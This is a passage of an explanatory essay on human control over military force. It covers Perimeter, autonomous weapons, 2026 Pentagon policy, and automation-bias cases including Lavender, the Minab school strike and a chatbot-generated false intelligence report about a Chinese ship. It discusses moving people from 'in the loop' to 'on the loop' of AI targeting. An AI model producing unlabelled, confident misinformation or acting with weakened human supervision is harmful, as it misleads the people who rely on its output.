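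Refusal is even less effective in a Minuteman squadron, where votes from any two of the five crews can launch the missiles. If each officer independently refuses with probability 10 per cent, the chance that a given two-person crew does not vote is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. At least four crews must withhold their votes to stop a launch, and the chance of that is about 0.6 per cent. If the rules instead required all five crews to vote, the same refusal rate would give a 65 per cent chance of stopping the launch.

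Involving more people can also make violence more likely if any one of them can start it. Suppose each of thirty command centres has a 1 in 30 chance of acting on a false order, roughly the share that did so in the Soviet incident. If they decide independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one acts. The same applies to frightened soldiers facing a crowd.

Machines running the same software are an extreme case of correlation. If 50 identical weapons receive the same information and order, they will all attack or all refuse, apart from any randomness in the software. If an attack required all 50 people to agree, replacing them with these machines removes most of the protection, even if the machines refuse as often as the average person did. If one mistake could start the violence, the machines might make a disaster rarer but much larger, because they would all make the mistake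 at once. Different designs, sensors or training data can make machines less alike. Armies can also vary the people involved. Chatham House recommends including people with different kinds of expertise in nuclear decisions, though it accepts that this may make the decisions slower.

### What a veto costs

A person who can stop a mistaken response can also stop a correct one. Suppose an operator dismisses 90 per cent of false alarms and 20 per cent of real ones. How often he is right depends on what share of the alarms are real. The table shows the results for 10,000 alarms in a calm period, when 1 in 1,000 is real, and 10,000 in a severe crisis, when 1 in 10 is real.

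| Out of 10,000 alarms | Calm period | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms he dismisses | 8,991 | 8,100 |
| False alarms he confirms | 999 | 900 |
| Real attacks he confirms | 8 | 800 |
| Real attacks he dismisses | 2 | 200 |
| Chance that an alarm he confirms is real | 0.8% | 47% |
| Chance that an alarm he dismisses is real | 0.02% | 2.4% |

In the calm period, a government that fired on every alarm the operator confirmed would start 999 wars by mistake to respond early to 8 real attacks. It could justify this only if waiting during a real attack were about 125 times worse than starting a war by mistake. In the crisis, the number of mistaken wars would almost equal the number of early responses to real attacks, and the operator would also dismiss 200 real attacks. The operator is equally accurate in both periods, so the difference comes entirely from the prior odds.

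How much damage a wrong dismissal does depends on whether enough weapons would survive the attack to retaliate later.

Waiting for evidence from a separate source reduces both kinds of error. Suppose ground radar detects 90 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms only 1 in 1,000 false alarms. In the calm period, the 1,007 alarms the operator confirmed would shrink to about eight, seven of them real. This works only if the radar and the operator make mistakes for different reasons. If the satellites and radar both detected a real missile test and both registered it as an attack, the radar would add little.

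Nobody knows how often duty officers would dismiss a warning of a real attack, because there has never been one. The record contains only false alarms, so an officer who dismissed every warning unread would have been right every time. Exercises can help estimate the rate, but people may behave differently when they know or suspect that an alarm is a test.

Refusing orders involves the same trade-off. Suppose 1 in 1,000 orders is criminal, and a soldier refuses nine out of ten criminal orders but also, by mistake, one in a hundred lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, he will refuse 9 criminal orders and about 100 lawful ones, so roughly 92 per cent of his refusals will be wrong. Whether an army should want such a soldier depends on how much harm his mistakes do. If his officer can explain and repeat the order, preventing nine crimes may be worth a hundred delays. If his unit is under fire, some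 of those delays may get people killed.

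## How far have people been removed from military decisions so far?

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, a system that could retaliate for a nuclear attack after the country's leaders were dead. Colonel Valery Yarynich got the troubled project working, and it went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Perimeter's designers left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker, though people often describe it as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself.

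### Perimeter

What outsiders know about Perimeter comes mostly from interviews with Yarynich and other Soviet veterans, and the details vary. The usual description has five steps:

1. In a crisis, a senior leader switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists three signs: tremors in the ground, flashes of light and jumps in air pressure.
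3. If the sensors found these signs, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If a link still worked, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that somebody was alive to give orders.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed directly to the officers in the bunker. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, gives this sequence, which matches better-sourced accounts.
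5. The officers, three of them in Beudot's account, could then fire command missiles. These would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles.

A false alarm like Petrov's could not have set this off, because Perimeter's sensors looked for explosions and not for missiles on their way.

Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Yarynich and others for *Wired* in 2009, reported their argument that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel he has to fire before he is killed. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, since his forces would retaliate even if he were killed. The argument is good but incomplete, because an attack might also destroy his missiles in their silos. Soviet planners accepted that risk because they expected to retaliate with the few launchers that survived. American planners, who kept the option of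 launching on warning, would have benefited less from a similar system.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred the United States. This fits the veterans' claim that it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, though the Soviet military kept almost everything secret.

The officers in the bunker were a weak check, because they would have known little beyond what their instruments showed and had orders for exactly this situation. Perimeter also bypassed the missile crews by sending the codes directly to the missiles, which could fire even if their crews were dead. The United States had rockets with a similar purpose until 1991, but those broadcast orders to crews, who still had to turn their keys.

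Such sensors can register natural events as an attack. In February 2013 a meteor exploded near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, with a bright flash, a shock wave and a tremor that seismometers recorded. If somebody had switched Perimeter on, it might have registered a nuclear explosion. But the system should still have waited, because the General Staff could respond. The danger would be greater if an accident during a real crisis also cut communications.

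In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, called in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* for an American "dead hand", an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles would soon leave a president too little time to decide. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, responded the next month that he was as keen on military AI as anyone, but nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated. Critics also pointed out that nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to train such a system on.

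Despite its name, the proposal was close to the opposite of Perimeter. Perimeter let Soviet leaders wait for explosions before retaliating, while Lowther and McGiffin wanted a machine that could respond within shrinking warning times. On the night of Petrov's alarm, such a machine would have received a report of five missiles with the highest reliability rating, and no radar data to contradict it.

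### What runs without approval now

For decades, some weapons have been able to fire without human approval. Since 1980 the US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles from the ground, also have an automatic mode. Their crews are "on the loop", meaning they can watch and intervene. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship will hit it in less than 40 seconds, so the ship could be lost if someone had to approve each shot.

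In Ukraine, many attack drones can now finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. The pilot chooses a target on the video feed and locks onto it, and onboard software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, where jamming is usually worst. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that this software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

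The Pentagon would call such a drone semi-autonomous. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes its definition, which covers weapons that attack only targets or groups of targets "selected by an operator". The pilot still chooses the target, but once the radio link is lost he can no longer steer the drone away if a civilian walks into view.

Other weapons choose their own targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. There is much less evidence of weapons choosing human targets. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya without a link to an operator, but it did not show that the drones had selected anyone themselves. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) cautions that public information often does not reveal how far people were involved in a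 particular attack. Governments can exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to impress buyers and enemies, or play it down to avoid criticism.

Software that proposes targets, such as the Pentagon's Maven, leaves the decision to a person but does much of the work beforehand. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of them, including projects to identify targets automatically. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment.

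The Pentagon is planning to go further. In April 2026, weeks after it announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, it revised its doctrine for choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report on the unpublished document, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements could be true, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes what may come next.

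### Why armed forces automate

Speed is the reason officers give most often, and it is convincing for missile defence but less so for a planned strike on a building, which will usually still be there in an hour. The doctrine also aims to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it, which can matter for a moving target such as a missile launcher. But an army that automates to hit moving targets may end up using the same fast process for buildings.

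In Ukraine, jamming is a stronger reason to let drones act without a pilot in the last seconds of an attack. If the enemy can block the signal, the choice may be between a drone that finishes the attack alone and one that crashes.

Armies also don't have enough people. Suppose 200 drones attack a base within ten minutes and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one. One operator can check 20, so the base needs ten operators who do nothing else. Automating the defence might let one person supervise all of it. Cost also encourages automation. According to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), Ukraine adopted drones because it was short of armour and aircraft, and by one estimate they cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties.

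Finally, each side fears that the other will automate first. According to the doctrine, future speeds and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require completely autonomous systems. This reasoning can be correct for each country and still leave both worse off. If two navies both let their ships return fire automatically, neither gains an advantage in speed, but a mistake on one ship can start an exchange of fire before any officer has looked at it. A country can't avoid this by holding back alone, which is the best argument for an international agreement.

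American policy in 2026 reflects these reasons. In January the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to make it an "AI-first" fighting force and told officials that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. It would join the eleven existing combatant commands, each of which runs American forces in one region or for one kind of task. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners aim to choose a commander by 7 January and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

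The command does not exist yet, and accounts differ on who can create it. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress afterwards, although the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation.

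The command's name suggests a bigger change than its mission does. Its planners describe the job as building and sustaining large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, and a remote pilot may still make every decision for such a system. The published mission does not specify who approves an attack. But a force with thousands of drones will soon run short of pilots, so the command will probably increase the pressure to let one person supervise many drones.

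### What the rules require

| Rule | What it requires | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | It binds the Pentagon, which can rewrite it |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | It is law, but it states a policy and sets no penalty |
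| US–China statement (November 2024) | The leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons (since 2023) | Governments should address the risks of autonomous weapons and negotiate rules | No |
| Seventh Review Conference (November 2026) | Experts should draw up an international instrument within two years | It sets no limits on weapons |
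| International humanitarian law | Attackers must spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions | Yes, but it does not require a person to approve each attack |

The American directive is the most detailed of these rules on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to "allow" people to exercise judgement. It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, though people often misread it that way. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. A Pentagon official explained that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

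The directive does require three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the forces can use them. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended must also stop or get further input. But supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against missiles and other objects do not need the senior approvals, and the deputy defense secretary can waive them when the military need is urgent. The directive does not apply to mines, so it would probably not have covered the SM-70 on the East German border.

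Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clarify what "appropriate" means. Pentagon officials have defended the flexibility, because a gun that shoots at missiles needs a different amount of supervision from a weapon that attacks people. That is reasonable, but the flexibility leaves the Pentagon to decide whether it has followed its own rule. Britain's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", is just as flexible.

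In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. He also wanted AI systems that "respect the chain of command", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the time, the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over limits on how it could use the company's AI. Because one administration can change the directive in three months, it is useful for guiding engineers but a poor guarantee to anyone else.

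International talks have not produced binding rules on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia seems to have obstructed the most. Diplomats told reporters that its procedural objections had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

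The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but the countries that blocked binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The conference's Swiss president also welcomed it, because the convention's members had agreed to start drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons after more than ten years of discussion. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

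Supporters could avoid needing Russia's consent by writing a treaty outside the convention, as governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left it because they feared an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same problem, since the states most likely to stay out are among those building the weapons.

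### What the launch rules leave out

These nuclear commitments all concern the decision to use nuclear weapons or the steps that carry it out, and have much less to do with how a president comes to believe that his country is under attack. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make those decisions for them. A military could follow that principle while software assessed the warnings, estimated the enemy's intentions and ranked the president's options. The president would still have to approve a launch, but he might have only six minutes to check the software's work.

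In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, and it repeated this in 2024 guidance on AI. This rule was broader than Congress's, which covered only execution, because "informing" would include at least some warnings and advice. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump's June memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum on AI and national security along with its guidance. Directive 3000.09 does not replace that guidance, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

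Even a promise to keep people involved in the warnings would not be enough if software had already combined the evidence. In June 1980, officers recognised that an attack warning was false because each command post's screens showed a different number of missiles and the sensors showed none. A program that merged all the data into one estimate might have hidden those contradictions, leaving the officers with much less to check.

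A program that tracked the positions of the sun and the satellite might also have helped Petrov's crew by warning them that reflected sunlight could look like a launch that night. None of the rules distinguishes software that helps officers question a warning from software that only makes the warning look more certain. A rule that did so might require each command post to receive data from at least two kinds of sensor before any program combines the data.

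## Why do people in the loop approve mistakes?

A person who approves an attack can stop a mistake only if they notice it. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard, although the ship's system had tracked the plane correctly.

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and climbed along a civilian air corridor towards Dubai while the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. About seven minutes after takeoff, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at what he believed was an F-14 fighter diving at his ship. A Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty later compared the crew's reports with the tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

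| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, at about 12,000 feet when Rogers fired | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Faster, and accelerating |
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. An operator had pointed his identification equipment at the airport and apparently did not move it as the airliner flew away. The imagined descent is harder to explain. Fogarty's team thought men under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. Later analysts noticed that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American plane that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen the descending plane's altitude.

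*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) calls automation bias a primary cause of the disaster, saying that Aegis labelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed the label over contrary data. The Navy's findings don't fit this well. The crew mislabelled the plane after misreading the data, and Aegis supplied the contrary data, so they would have done better to trust Aegis more. But once somebody had called the plane an F-14, the others treated this as a fact.

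Rogers also knew what could happen to a captain who waited. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark, another American ship in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had removed the Stark's captain for failing to defend it. Some evidence suggested that the plane approaching the Vincennes was not hostile, but nobody had time to use it properly. A sailor on the Vincennes looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was watching the same plane and judged it harmless, but the decision was not his.

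### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets. On 23 March 2003, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew couldn't compare their picture of the airspace with the one at headquarters.

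On 2 April the Patriot system misidentified an American Hornet as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers to get ready without realising that they were in automatic mode, and the system fired by itself. Unlike the soldiers who fired at the Tornado, who were in the loop and approved a mistake, this crew was on the loop and did not know that it needed to intervene.

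In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties and Iraq had launched nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots defended, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. Yet the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the software. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, argued that people who mostly watch a machine don't get enough practice to take over when it fails.

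### What the experiments found

The Tornado case is a better example of automation bias than the Vincennes. Psychologists have also reproduced the effect in laboratories. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that warned them of problems. When the computer missed a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

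Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and her colleagues, every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Some of the men on the Vincennes may likewise have remembered a descent that never happened.

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave a military task to a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, in a study published in 2024. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled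 off among people who knew a lot.

This suggests a short introductory course on AI could make an officer's judgement worse. But Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public and their mistakes had no consequences, so the study is better evidence of who is likely to over-trust a machine than of how often soldiers do.

There is less evidence about serving officers. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and reported in 2023 that many distrusted AI-enabled weapons but still supported adopting them. However, people who say they distrust a machine may still fail to overrule it. The pilots in Mosier's study shut down the engine because of a warning message alone, but later said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

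### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli army had used in Gaza. Six intelligence officers said it rated people there by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of the officers as a "rubber stamp".

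One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in such roles. This would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a policeman, a militant's relative or someone given a militant's old phone.

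The army replied that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. This conflicts with the officers' account only in part, because the army was describing the system's purpose and rules, while the officers were describing how people used it in the first weeks of the war. The officers are anonymous and nobody outside has been able to audit the records, but six people independently confirming the broad practice is fairly strong evidence.

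The number of targets is probably a large part of the explanation. Arab News reports that Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day with the help of such systems. An army that produces targets this quickly has to hire many more reviewers, delay attacks or accept shorter reviews.

### The school at Minab

The United States began its attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from just over 150 to at least 175.

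The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards naval compound, but by 2026 it had its own entrances, a playground and walls separating it from the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry.

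American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Defense One (2026), its main functions were generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage. Anthropic's Claude model ran inside it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said people always made the final decision on what to shoot.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict:

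- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports former officials' view that analysts had probably put the compound on a target list long before the war. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.
- Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without enough human supervision. He also cites officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.
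- The Pentagon has not released its full investigation. Officials familiar with it blamed outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

None of these accounts establishes that a machine chose the school by itself. The false label was in the database before Maven processed it, so AI did not create the original error. It is still unknown whether AI moved the school up the list or gave reviewers a reason to look less carefully. It is also unknown whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

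A thousand strikes in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent longer than that on the school, since a fixed building can be checked months in advance. The more important problem was that the database listed the building as a valid military target, so every reviewer who consulted it would have seen the same thing. Iranian business listings showed the school, but someone had to look outside the database to find them.

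### The Chinese ship

That spring, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Four sources told CNN that forces had moved to intercept the ship. Two said an armed party was preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated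 false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

Shortly before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports this sequence but doesn't explain why they looked again. They may have had a routine final review, or somebody may have noticed that the claim was strange. A routine review would probably catch the next such error, but relying on somebody to notice might not.

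The assessment check succeeded, but late. No one has reported that anybody else was about to stop the boarding. The claim that the incident "almost started a war" is weaker, because it comes from one anonymous source and a war would still have required China to respond with force. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but it doesn't explain why everyone else believed the report. They apparently didn't know a chatbot had identified the cargo, and trusted the report because its format usually meant a trained person had weighed the evidence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question their sources. She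 thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

### What Petrov had that they lacked

People who defend keeping a human in the loop often have Petrov in mind, but his situation was unusual.

| Case | Time for the decision | Separate evidence | Reasons to doubt the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | None yet, but radar data would follow | New and faulty system; only five missiles |
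| Vincennes, 1988 | About 7 minutes, during a battle | Airline timetable; another ship's judgement | The plane was in a civilian corridor |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Almost none; poor communications | Most aircraft in the area were friendly |
| Lavender, 2023 | Reportedly 20 seconds | Available, but officers often did not consult it | A known error rate of about 10% |
| Minab, 2026 | Possibly years | Recent images, public listings, the 2019 note | None visible in the target database |
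| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown | The original intelligence on the manifest | Hidden by the standard format |

More time would have helped the crews of 1988 and 2003, but it might not have saved the school, because people had already had years to correct its entry. Knowing that a system makes mistakes is not enough either, because Lavender's users knew this and approved its targets anyway.

Petrov had a clear idea of what a real attack should look like, and the alarm did not match it. An officer approving his fortieth building of the day has no such expectation, because a wrongly labelled building looks much like a correctly labelled one. Petrov also had only one alarm to judge, and an error could have destroyed his country. A reviewer who sees hundreds of targets, most of them correctly labelled, learns that careful checking rarely changes anything.

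Approving the alarm would have been safer for Petrov's career, as approval often is for reviewers now. He later told the BBC that if he had confirmed the attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". An officer who rejects a real target can expect to be asked why the enemy escaped. If he approves a false one, he shares the blame with the analyst who entered it, the engineers who built the software and the commander who ordered the strike.

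In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That is a reasonable legal principle, but it may not affect how people feel when they press the button. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI can obscure people's sense of responsibility and so make them more willing to use force. Crootof points out that the law also leaves a gap, because an honest mistake is not a war crime.

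### Can the check be restored?

Crootof thinks careful design of the whole process could prevent most of these errors, and experiments partly support this. In a study published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the computer had missed. Putting two people at the controls did not reduce either error. In a separate experiment that year, participants made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

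A second officer's approval of a target therefore adds little if both officers are reading the same screen. Evidence from a separate source would help much more, and machines could supply some of it. After Minab, Central Command added public data to its targeting process and began using AI to recheck what buildings are used for, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automatic search of maps and business listings might well have found the school. Some defence officials still think a similar mistake is likely, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian news site 72news. Their fear is reasonable, since public data can also be out of date, and reviewers may come to trust the new check as they trusted the old database.

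Slowing down would be less of a burden than commanders tend to suggest, at least for fixed targets. Suppose a proper check, with recent satellite images and a search of public records, takes half an hour. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, which about 42 people could do in one 12-hour shift. They could do most of it before a war began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By then American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets and the war was in its ninth month.

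Finding the 42 people may be harder than paying them. Jack Shanahan, who ran Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely fill targeting jobs in 2017, after the military had spent two decades focused on counterterrorism. The Pentagon later hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but Crootof writes that Hegseth eliminated their posts. By February 2026, the month of the strike, the office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

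Some fixes are simpler. With a label, officers would have known that a chatbot had identified the ship's cargo, but Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that American agencies have no common standard for verifying AI-generated information. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues for a mandatory pause and independent audit after grave civilian harm. These measures could not have saved the school, but they would give commanders a reason to check the next target, because a mistake would delay them too.

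None of this would help a Patriot crew much when they have a minute to decide. Their best protection is a working link to other radars and a reliable way to identify friendly aircraft, and somebody has to arrange both before the alarm. Without them, a commander can still hold fire unless a missile is clearly heading for the battery, and accept that he may sometimes lose a radar to avoid killing his own pilots.

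## Would machines show more restraint than people in war?

A Patriot crew that waits too long may die, and so may soldiers at a checkpoint when a car fails to slow down. If a robot waits too long, the army loses a machine. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), builds on this difference to argue that robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He gives six reasons:

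- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of its target.
- Its sensors may become much better than a soldier's eyes and ears.
- It need not feel fear, anger or frustration.
- It need not bend new information to fit what it already expects, as the crew of the Vincennes did.
- It can combine information from more sources before it fires.
- In a mixed unit it could watch the soldiers and report crimes, which might deter some of them.

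Arkin's evidence about people is stronger than his evidence about machines. He relies partly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. But he also cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that most infantrymen never fired, which Marshall probably did not measure. Even if Marshall was right, this would be an argument against robots, because a soldier's reluctance to shoot protects people.

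Several of the benefits Arkin describes do not require an autonomous weapon. A remote pilot is also out of danger, so he can wait, and he can use the same sensors. But Arkin points out that crews have misused remotely piloted drones too, and that distance can make killing feel unreal, so a safe operator is not necessarily a careful one. A camera is enough to record crimes, but somebody must be willing to act on what it shows. At My Lai the brigade commander reported the deaths as accidents, so a robot's video would have helped most if it had gone to someone outside the brigade.

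### How the ethical governor works

Arkin also designed software to make a robot obey the laws of war, and his team published a prototype in 2009. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it gives a compulsory second opinion on every attack:

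1. People authorise the robot to use force on a mission and accept responsibility for it.
2. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack.
3. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". If the robot is not certain enough of what the target is, it may not fire.
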